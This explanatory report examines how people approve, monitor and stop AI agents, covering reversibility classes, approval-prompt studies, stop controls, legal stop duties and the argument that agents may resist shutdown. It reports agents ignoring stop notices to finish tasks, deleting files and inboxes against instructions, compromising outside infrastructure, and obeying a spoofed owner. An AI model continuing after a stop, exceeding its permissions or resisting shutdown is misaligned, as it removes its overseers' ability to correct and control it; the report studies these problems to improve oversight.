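Suppose the entry moves silently. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's software asks about R2 to R4, so the user gets prompts at steps 4, 5 and 6. The prompt at step 4 concerns the May hotel and may not mention June, so she rightly allows it. The prompt at step 5 is the first to show 10–11 June, and if she notices, she can still correct the error with two edits. If she had instead approved a budget of $500 for bookings and fees, steps 4 and 5 would run without prompting her. She would first see the date in the email prompt, when the repair would cost $150.

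This also shows that the classes don't identify mistakes. Step 4 is among the hardest to reverse, but it isn't a mistake. The mistake begins at step 2, which is easy to reverse and triggers no prompt. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't replace judgements about how severe an action is or whether the user authorised it.

### Sorting real tools

Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 of the tools R0 (changes nothing), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). More than half of the 203 tools that change something are therefore in R4. Waghmare and Sufi's software also puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4. These counts don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

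The labels are drafts that the paper's two authors, Waghmare and Sufi, prepared with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rating 148 and leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 of his 148 ratings (51%) matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Because Sufi is an author and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches, the paper declines to call the result a measure of accuracy or an independent agreement.

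The review confirmed 28 of the 34 sampled tools labelled R0 and 30 of the 34 labelled R4, but only one of the 31 labelled R1. It moved the other 30 into higher classes, mostly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Reads and plainly irreversible actions seem easy to recognise. A wrong label does most damage in the reversible class, because it lets the agent act first and report afterwards. The paper's recovery experiments also suggest that reversibility is hard to label, since the same action could be recoverable in one setting and not in another.

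Harness developers could avoid this work by using the hints that MCP tools can carry, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive and whether it reaches the outside world. Under the protocol's specification, developers should not trust hints from an untrusted source. The hints also can't mark an action as compensable. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their classes, 118 differed from the draft labels. Under their default policy, relying on the hints would have let 20 tools run without the approval their labels required, and would have prompted the user for 41 tools whose labels didn't require it.

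### Replaying old runs

Finer classes should ideally stop more harmful actions while interrupting the user less. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The researchers applied several approval rules to the recordings and counted the points where each rule would have paused the agent.

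The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the action responsible could be identified in 29 of them. A simple rule that requires approval for every write but no reads would have paused 18 of those 29 actions. The paper's own rule would have paused all 29. It also takes into account what the agent has done so far. Once the agent has read data, any action that could carry data out is classed as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

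All 11 extra cases come from treating web retrieval as a possible leak. Fetching a page, though it looks read-only, sends a request to an outside server, and the address can contain data the agent has just read. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, their rule paused the same 18 cases as the simple rule. This is a good reason to distrust the label "read-only" on anything that contacts the internet, but it is weak evidence for the five classes themselves. The researchers also caution against taking 29 of 29 as a general rate of attack prevention.

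The classes didn't reduce interruptions either. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the new rule would have paused 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. Both rules would have paused for about one action in five, or 1.6 prompts per run. Waghmare and Sufi had hoped for fewer interruptions, but they report that the data don't support this.

A replay also can't show what a user would have done at each pause, and a pause prevents an attack only if the user then refuses the action.

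### What users do with approval prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

The gap between the 97% approval rate for actions and the 39% figure for plans suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a shell command that follows dozens of others. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the actions are probably harmless. The 39% figure also doesn't prove that people find dangerous steps in plans. A user may send a plan back because she wants a different design, and participants in the earlier GPT-3.5 experiment trusted most of the flawed plans they saw.

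Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

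*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that earlier research on permission prompts had established that people pay less attention to a warning each time it recurs. Security researchers call this problem approval fatigue. Checking the finished work can't replace approving actions, because what an agent does while writing code may leave no trace in the code.

Better approval prompts might help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that products show the most information for file edits and whole plans, and the least for single commands, which account for most prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a prompt that links the pending action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect. For the workshop's hotel, such a prompt might read: "Book 10–11 June, $150 to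 cancel. The agenda and calendar already show these dates, and the next step sends them to 40 guests."

### The study with 1,053 testers

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which used the results to justify replacing most of the prompts. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, a language-model classifier decides whether an action may run.

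Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's decision. The command never ran. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

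Testers also became less vigilant over time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

According to the published counts, the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Together they blocked 937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%, so adding a person who reads every prompt gained 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have blocked 13.6% of the classifier's misses, or about 16. They apparently did worse on the commands that the classifier missed than on the others. A person who sees only the few actions that a classifier flags as uncertain might do much better, but the study didn't test that arrangement.

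The study's figures should be treated with caution because Anthropic sells the product, tested its own classifier and published the results in the announcement of the new default. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or give a false-alarm rate for the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong click did them no harm. A developer whose own database is at stake would presumably read more carefully. But even at three times the testers' rate, she would block only 41% of the dangerous commands, so the classifier probably does block more of them than people do, even if the gap is not as large as the study found.

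Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

### What a classifier can and can't judge

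Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, explains how the classifier works. The harness first sorts actions into tiers that roughly follow the reversibility classes. Built-in tools that can't change anything run freely. Edits to files inside the project also run freely because the user can review them through version control. The classifier assesses the rest, including shell commands and anything that reaches an outside service.

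The system works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking, then a second stage reasons at length about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, the two stages together miss more dangerous actions than the filter alone. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

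When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user how to proceed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't authorised it to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier treated such requests as permission. The workshop poses the same problem. The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, and the user never typed "10–11 June", so strictly it should block the booking. But she did type "move the workshop out of May", and the classifier tends to interpret such broad instructions too generously. It also can't determine where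 the date came from, because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the results of those actions.

In the engineering post, Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its tests therefore support replacing inattentive approval, which most users seem to give, with a classifier. They don't show how the classifier compares with a careful reader who gets three prompts a day.

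### Asking beforehand or watching

A user can let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Experienced users do this more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

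Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent rather than losing interest in overseeing it, and argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action. This interpretation is plausible, though the company has an obvious stake in it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users who answer every prompt can correct the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time.

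Watching the agent can work when the run is short and the actions are reversible. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest 0.1% exceeded 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people would follow a scrolling list for that long. The user loses little by noticing a bad edit a minute late, because she can reverse it. Watching can't protect her against the email to 40 guests, which she sees only after it has been sent.

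If irreversible actions are rare, an agent can ask about each one without interrupting the user often. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that its customers' agents took through its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 300 actions would contain two or three. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, an agent would pause about 65 times in 300 actions, going by the rate in the replay, partly because the rule also covers compensable actions. The samples also differ, since nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's were software engineering, while the replay included airline bookings and retail orders. An agent that handles mail and travel is likely to need approval more often than a coding agent. In the workshop example, three of the six steps need it.

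### When a check is worth its cost

The number of prompts matters because not every prompt is worth showing. A prompt is worth showing if *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the user notices the error when asked, *L* is the loss she avoids by refusing, and *c* is the burden of asking her.

If the June hotel booking has a 5% chance of being wrong and the user is as attentive as the average tester in Anthropic's study, asking for her approval saves an expected 0.05 × 0.136 × $150, or about $1. The ten seconds she spends answering cost 10 cents at $36 an hour. For a silent calendar move that she can fix in twenty seconds, the expected saving is a small fraction of a cent, so the harness shouldn't ask. If she has already answered 50 prompts and *d*, her chance of catching an error, has dropped to 5%, the hotel prompt saves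 only about 38 cents. Each needless prompt therefore takes up her time and makes the useful prompts less effective. She would probably catch more errors in her own dates than the testers did in the study, but the same logic applies.

This treats each action separately, but in a real run one mistake spoils later steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues model that dependence in *When Should Users Check?* (2026). They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the result was wrong, participants typically checked the steps from the start to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo everything from there. In an example of one common kind of error, the agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. An approval prompt should therefore display the values the harness will pass to the tool, not the agent's description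 of them.

Their model computes the expected time to finish a task if the user has verified everything up to step *i* and next checks at step *j*. It adds up:

- the time to check step *j*
- the expected time for the rest of the task if everything up to *j* is right, multiplied by the probability of that
- for each step where the first error might have occurred, the probability that it occurred there, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work up to *j* and finish the task from the last correct step

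The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the best place for the next check from every point. If each step has a 12.5% chance of error, an eight-step shopping task has only a 34% chance of finishing without an error, so checks along the way are worthwhile. The algorithm schedules fewer checks as agents become more reliable.

In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, these intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%) compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

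The setup favours intermediate checks, since six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, far more than users of a good agent would meet. Participants also compared the schedule only with a check at the end, and Zhou and colleagues tested it against several other strategies only in simulations. The model assumes that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly. The 13.6% in Anthropic's study makes that hard to accept, although confirming that a shopping cart holds the right items is easier than assessing a shell command. The model also counts only time, so an email to the wrong people counts the same as an edit to a draft that takes equally long. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

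Reversibility and timing thus lead to different choices about when to ask for approval. If approval depended only on reversibility, the harness would let the workshop agent write 10–11 June into the agenda and would first ask the user when an action involved money or outsiders. The timing results favour a check at step 2, because three later steps (the calendar entry, the June hotel and the email) depend on the date. Both criteria can be met with few prompts. The user confirms the date once, either in the plan or when the agent first uses it. The harness then allows the agenda edit and a silent calendar move, and lets the agent cancel and book hotels for that date within a budget she has set. It holds the email until she has seen the date, the text and the 40 addresses.

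## Stopping an agent that is running

Approval prompts can't catch every error. Once it has a budget for hotels, the workshop agent works through several steps without asking again, so the user may notice the wrong dates while it is still running and have to stop it. A complete stop, or halt, is the point after which the agent and everything it started take no further action. A stop button may not achieve that, because it acts on one part of the system and other parts can keep running.

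### Where a stop can act

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Further requests, if the model complies | Everything, if it doesn't |
| The harness loop | Further calls to the model and further actions | An action already under way, and any program it started |
| The operating-system process | The program the user ends | Other processes, scheduled jobs, requests already sent |
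| Credentials | New access to an account | Work the service has already accepted |
| Sub-agents and remote jobs | Each job that receives the stop | Any job missing from the harness's records |

Sending a message is the weakest of these ways to stop an agent. The model receives the message only when the harness next calls it, so a message sent during a two-minute script has no effect until the script finishes. Some harnesses also hold messages until the current turn ends. Even after receiving the message, the model may not comply.

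The harness can stop the loop regardless of what the model outputs, because only the harness carries out the model's requests. But an action that has already started often runs as a separate program, which keeps running if the harness only ends its own loop.

The user can end the agent's process. Unix-like systems have one signal for requesting that a program exit, which gives it time to close its files, and another for ending it at once. Either signal reaches only the processes the user sends it to. A server that the agent launched in the background may have detached from the harness and keep running, and a job scheduled for midnight has no process to signal yet. If the agent runs in a container, which groups everything started inside it, the user can end all of those processes together, but not a job running on someone else's computer.

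Revoking an agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to accounts) makes services refuse its new requests, even those from processes that nobody has found. However, some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, so access can outlast the revocation. Revocation also hinders repairs, because an agent without access to the hotel account can't cancel the June booking. If the agent has been using the user's own login, revoking it locks her out too, which is a good reason to give the agent its own login.

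The harness has to separately stop any sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of the job, and any jobs on remote machines. To do this, it has to record each one as it starts and send each one the stop command. It can also use leases in case a record or a connection fails. A lease lets a job run for, say, 30 seconds, and the job must end unless the harness renews the lease. When the renewals stop, every job that checks its lease ends within 30 seconds, plus the time it needs to finish any action it can't interrupt.

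Blocking an agent at the system it is attacking may not stop the agent itself. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in an internal test compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law handles stopping machines, reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but could not stop the agents.

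### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that her agent had begun deleting her email inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she sends instant messages ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

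According to PC Gamer, she first wrote "do not do that" and then tried several variations on "stop", but never the word by itself. Someone replied to her that the bare word makes OpenClaw abort whatever it is doing, and that she should repeat it if several tasks are waiting. If that's right, the harness acted on that exact word and passed everything else typed in the same chat window to the model as ordinary conversation. Few people would remember to send only that word while their email was disappearing. A separate stop button would avoid the problem, as would a harness that pauses whenever a message arrives during a run and asks what the user wants.

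The reason the agent ignored "confirm before acting" is less certain. A widely repeated explanation is that the instruction was lost when the harness compressed the conversation. A harness can replace the older parts of a conversation with a summary when the context window is nearly full, and if the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. Neither Krebs on Security nor PC Gamer gives this as the cause, and confirming it would require a trace of the run.

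That explanation fits Yue's statement that the workflow had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox", since a real inbox would fill the context much sooner. But models also fail to follow instructions that are still in their context, so this is weak evidence. PC Gamer's writer wondered whether the incident had happened at all, since the evidence consists of one person's posts and screenshots. If it did happen, a harness rule that held every deletion for approval would have prevented it, whatever the cause.

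### Asking a model to stop

Yue's messages failed once, in one harness, but Munirathinam (2026) tested such requests repeatedly under controlled conditions in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, carried out a routine server check, looking up disk space, memory, uptime and the busiest programs before writing a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20.

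The agents did not stop in any of the 40 runs. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the check. They never mentioned the notice in their final reports when it was in the command output, but they acknowledged it in all 20 reports when it was a message, typically after completing every remaining command and writing the summary.

An agent may be right to ignore a notice in command output. Prompt injection also arrives through tool output, so developers generally want a model not to follow instructions found there, and Munirathinam concedes that a malicious server could use the notice to manipulate an agent. The other 20 runs are more worrying, because the agents treated the request as real and still finished the job. Even in those runs, the text was a formal notice addressed to any automated agent. A user who types "stop, the dates are wrong" might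 have more success, but the experiment didn't test that.

Not all models behave this way. On the same server task, with the notice in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs (80%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 94%), while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of 20. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and the Gemini model from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current agents. Anyone who plans to rely on messages has to test the model they are using, and test it again after each update.

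Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to the harness. An interceptor searched every tool result for the notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. With six models on a simulated task, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a notice before any further action, and let all 60 runs without one continue. When the harness left the decision to the same six models, 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 of its runs. The other five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100 runs, and none stopped in more than 5 of its 20.

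Munirathinam acknowledges that the result of 120 out of 120 is less impressive than it looks. Once the interceptor finds the notice, its code cannot let the loop continue, so the runs only tested whether the code worked with the ways six models request tools. They did not test whether an agent would cooperate. Stopping the loop is attractive because it doesn't require the agent's cooperation.

Requests to stop worked better before the agent had begun its task. When the server displayed a notice barring automated agents as the agent connected, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs (82.5%), with rates for individual models ranging from 55% to 100%. Munirathinam's explanation is that an agent loses little by withdrawing at that point, whereas stopping during the work conflicts with finishing the task. These short tests cannot settle whether an agent could have a real incentive to avoid being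 stopped.

### The cost of delay

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* rightly treats this as an allegation, because the only source is that post, which has since disappeared.

The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. One set of copies contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. When the agent deleted the old copies, the deletion followed the junctions into the live files. It removed about 55,550 files, though the developer wanted only about 7,300 of them deleted.

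That is about 468 live files a second. If the rate was steady, every ten seconds of delay cost roughly 4,700 files. The loss before a stop is

loss = rate × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for the stop to take effect)

If the developer had noticed after 30 seconds, taken 10 more to reach the right window, and ended the process instantly, about 18,700 files would already have been lost. To save nine-tenths of the files, the developer would have had to notice the problem, reach the window and end the process within about ten seconds in total.

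The kind of stop matters here as much as the speed, because only a stop that reached the deleting process could have saved files. No agent calls its model hundreds of times a second, so the deletion must have run as a program inside one action, or at most a few. The model would not have received a message until that program finished. Munirathinam's interceptor would have been no quicker, because it inspects tool results, which normally arrive when the tool is done. Ending the agent's loop would not have helped either if the program kept running.

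When an agent can do damage this fast, a limit set beforehand protects better than any stop button. If the developer had given the agent's account read-only access to the live folder, the operating system would have blocked the deletions. A cap of 100 deletions per run, enforced outside the agent, would have limited the loss to 100 files. A delay can also give the user time to press stop. The workshop agent's email to 40 guests goes out in a moment, but a mail tool could hold each message for a minute before sending it.

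### Leaving the work in a safe state

The file deletion is a reason to stop an agent as abruptly as possible, but in other jobs an abrupt stop does harm of its own. Perez compares agents with older machines that people have had to stop. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator to halt the steps at once, although even that can injure riders. Suddenly cutting everything off at a chemical plant can cause the very release that the operators want to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed order.

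IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. An agent's harness could offer similar options by killing the process, finishing the current step before ending, or pausing the loop with the conversation intact. A pause suits a user who isn't sure that anything is wrong, because little is lost if she was mistaken.

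The choice depends on how far the work has got. A safe state is one in which the user can leave the work unfinished without further harm. The workshop moves in and out of a safe state as the agent works.

| Last completed step | Condition of the workshop | Can the user leave it there? | Nearest safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the calendar and guest list | Nothing has changed | Yes | The present one |
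| 2. Change the shared agenda | Agenda in June, calendar in May | Only until a guest opens the agenda | Restore the agenda |
| 3. Move the calendar entry | Both show 10–11 June, and the May hotel booking stands | Only until a guest sees the dates | Correct or restore both |
| 4. Cancel the May hotel | No hotel at all | No, because rooms may sell out | Book a hotel for 17–18 June |
| 5. Book the June hotel | A hotel for the wrong dates | Only while the $150 terms last and no guest has seen the dates | Correct the dates and change the booking |
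| 6. Email the guests | 40 people have the wrong dates | No, because they may buy tickets | Send a correction |

Up to step 3, the user can return to a safe state by undoing the agent's steps. After step 4 she has to go forward, because the workshop needs a hotel. A harness that always completed the next step before stopping would usually be sensible, since the workshop would get a hotel, but here it would book the wrong week and cost her $150. Only she knows what is wrong, so the harness can't distinguish the two cases. She therefore needs one control that stops the agent at once, another that stops it at the next safe point, and a display of what it has finished and what it has left open.

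The agent could also avoid the gap by booking the new hotel before it cancels the old one. The workshop would then always have a hotel, and a stop between the two steps would leave two bookings that the user can cancel on known terms. This order costs nothing extra unless the May hotel raises its fee in the meantime. A developer can check any plan this way by asking, at each gap between steps, what would happen if the agent stopped there, and reordering the steps where the result would be bad.

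Some stops interrupt an action partway through. If the mail tool sends the messages one by one and the user stops it after the twentieth, half the guests have the new dates and half have the old ones, which may be more confusing than if they all had the same dates. If the harness ends after sending the hotel request but before the reply arrives, the trace contains a request with no result, and the hotel may or may not have made the booking. The harness should mark the outcome of such an action as unknown. Otherwise the user or the resumed agent could easily book a second time. A program that ends while writing a file can leave the file incomplete. Programmers usually guard against this by writing the complete new version under another name and then replacing the old file with it in a single operation.

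### Testing a stop

A developer can find out how well a stop works only by trying it during a run. The test needs a job that the agent would certainly have continued, and evidence that doesn't come from the agent. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Give the agent a long series of harmless actions that are easy to count, such as adding numbered entries to a calendar in a test account.
2. Let some runs finish without a stop, to confirm that the agent doesn't simply end early.
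3. In the other runs, issue the stop at different moments: while the model is producing text, while a tool is running, and while a sub-agent is at work. Use every control a real user would have, including the phone.
4. Note the time of the command, then count the actions that the calendar service itself recorded after that time.
5. Wait longer than the longest lease or token lifetime. Then look for surviving processes, scheduled jobs and remote tasks, and count again.
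6. Check whether the unfinished work is in a safe state.

The runs without a stop also help catch scoring errors. Munirathinam at first counted any final report containing the word "recuse" as an acknowledgement of the notice. But the test account was named "recuse-demo", so the word also appeared whenever an agent listed the running programs. The mistake was discovered when a run that had received no notice was scored as an acknowledgement.

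An agent that stops in all 120 test runs may still fail to stop in later ones. If each stop fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of 120 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹²⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 2.5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 2.5%. For *n* successes and no failures, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, so a tester would need about 3,000 successes in a row to lower it to one failure in a thousand.

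The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Munirathinam's 120 runs used a simulated task, a notice inside a tool result and an agent that did all its work within the loop. They didn't cover a background process that outlives the harness or a phone that loses its connection, and another 3,000 runs of the same kind wouldn't either. Twenty runs in each of several different conditions give a looser bound, about 14% for each condition, but are more likely to expose a design fault.

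### Who may stop an agent

Even when a stop control works, someone must have the authority to use it. Perez separates four questions: what a stop can technically reach, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Most of these are easy to answer for the workshop agent, since the user gave the instruction and can withdraw it. But the hotel can also close the agent's account, the user's employer can revoke its credentials, and the model's supplier can cut off access.

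A supplier's stop can be indiscriminate. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access to the public one returned only on 1 July. An agent running on either model would have lost it at whatever point it had reached in its task, perhaps after cancelling one hotel but before booking the next.

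Giving everyone the authority to stop an agent doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An agent's errors are much harder to see than a man in distress, so a team that shares an agent should probably assign one person to watch it.

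An agent can also obey the wrong person. In another case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and got the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Munirathinam's interceptor has a similar weakness, because anyone who can place the notice in a tool result can end the run. A hostile web page could end it just after the agent has cancelled the May hotel. A sensible compromise is to let many people pause an agent, require proof of identity for anything more drastic, and treat a request to delete or hand over something as a new instruction even if it includes the word "stop".

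Perez also tried to measure how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database, under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. The models found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. In the other 240 or so, somebody or something stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the obstacle was mostly a lack of clear authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly a lack of technical means in cases involving physical harms and agents.

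The 80% figure is limited evidence about agents, because a press report can omit a stop that took place, and a language model coding the report can't recover it. The incidents in such a collection also aren't a random sample, and many involve no running agent. For example, there is nothing to halt once a deepfake is circulating. Stops were more common for the more autonomous systems. The finding that agents mostly lack the technical means of being stopped is more useful, and it agrees with what happened to Yue's inbox.

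### Legal duties to provide a stop

The law covers little of this so far. Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may run again. In the United States, no law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system, although a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

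The best-known requirement, Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The supplier must provide such a system so that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*, current consolidated text).

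This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

A system already on the market by its starting date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An agent that only books hotels and moves meetings would probably fall outside both annexes.

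Article 14 requires that it be possible to stop a system and assumes that someone oversees it, but doesn't specify when that person must act, on what evidence, or who is responsible if the stop comes too late. Another article obliges an organisation using a system to suspend it if there is reason to think that it presents a risk. Perez objects that this provision also leaves open who gives the order and when operation may resume.

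Article 14 doesn't define a safe state either, and this may be the hardest part of the requirement to apply to an agent. A button that kills the harness could stop the workshop agent at any step. Stopping it after step 4 would leave 40 guests without a hotel, so if the article applied to such an agent, a kill switch alone would arguably not satisfy it.

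## Whether the agent has a reason to resist being stopped

A harness can stop an agent whatever its goal is, provided the agent cannot reach the stop control. An agent with wide access to a computer might be able to reach it, and then it matters whether avoiding the stop would help the agent achieve its goal. Most work on this question concerns shutdown, a stop after which the agent does not resume. Writers often say that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, meaning that it chooses as if it did. Their arguments don't require the agent to have feelings or to fear death.

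### The argument and its assumptions

Suppose the workshop agent always takes the action it expects to do most for its goal of moving the workshop. If the user shuts it down after step 4, nobody books the June hotel. Staying in operation therefore raises the chance that the workshop moves, and it would help with almost any other goal too. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized it in 2012. In their view, agents with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, including self-preservation.

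The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent chooses by predicted consequences, including those that come after the stop.
- The agent's model of the world includes the stop, and at least one available action changes the chance of it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the game-playing program MuZero as a case where this fails. MuZero has no information that people could switch it off and no means of preventing it, so its goals make no difference to whether it shuts down.
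- The agent treats its goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human override is a cost to an agent whatever its goal is, but only if the agent treats the goal as settled and the override as interference that corrects nothing.
- Nothing else the agent values outweighs the gain from staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. Showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't show that it helps with the whole set.

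Thorstad mainly asks whether the argument supports fears of an existential catastrophe, which is a much larger claim. A catastrophe would require the agent to avoid shutdown even when its actions would lead to disaster, and a disaster would also ruin most of the goals it might have. A user who only wants her agent to stop booking hotels needs less reassurance, but she also can't count on the threat of disaster to give the agent a reason to stop.

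An agent can ignore a request to stop without having any reason to avoid shutdown. The agents in Munirathinam's experiment that acknowledged the notice and completed the server check anyway may have given the first instruction more weight than the second. In the model in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), an agent with an incentive to avoid shutdown will accept a worse result on its task to lower its chance of being stopped. If the workshop agent sends its 40 emails after the user types "stop", it is carrying on with its task. If it delayed the emails to make sure first that she couldn't stop it, it would be avoiding shutdown. An agent that is only carrying on with its task does no more harm once the harness ends its loop, but one that is avoiding shutdown might interfere with the harness.

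### The off-switch game

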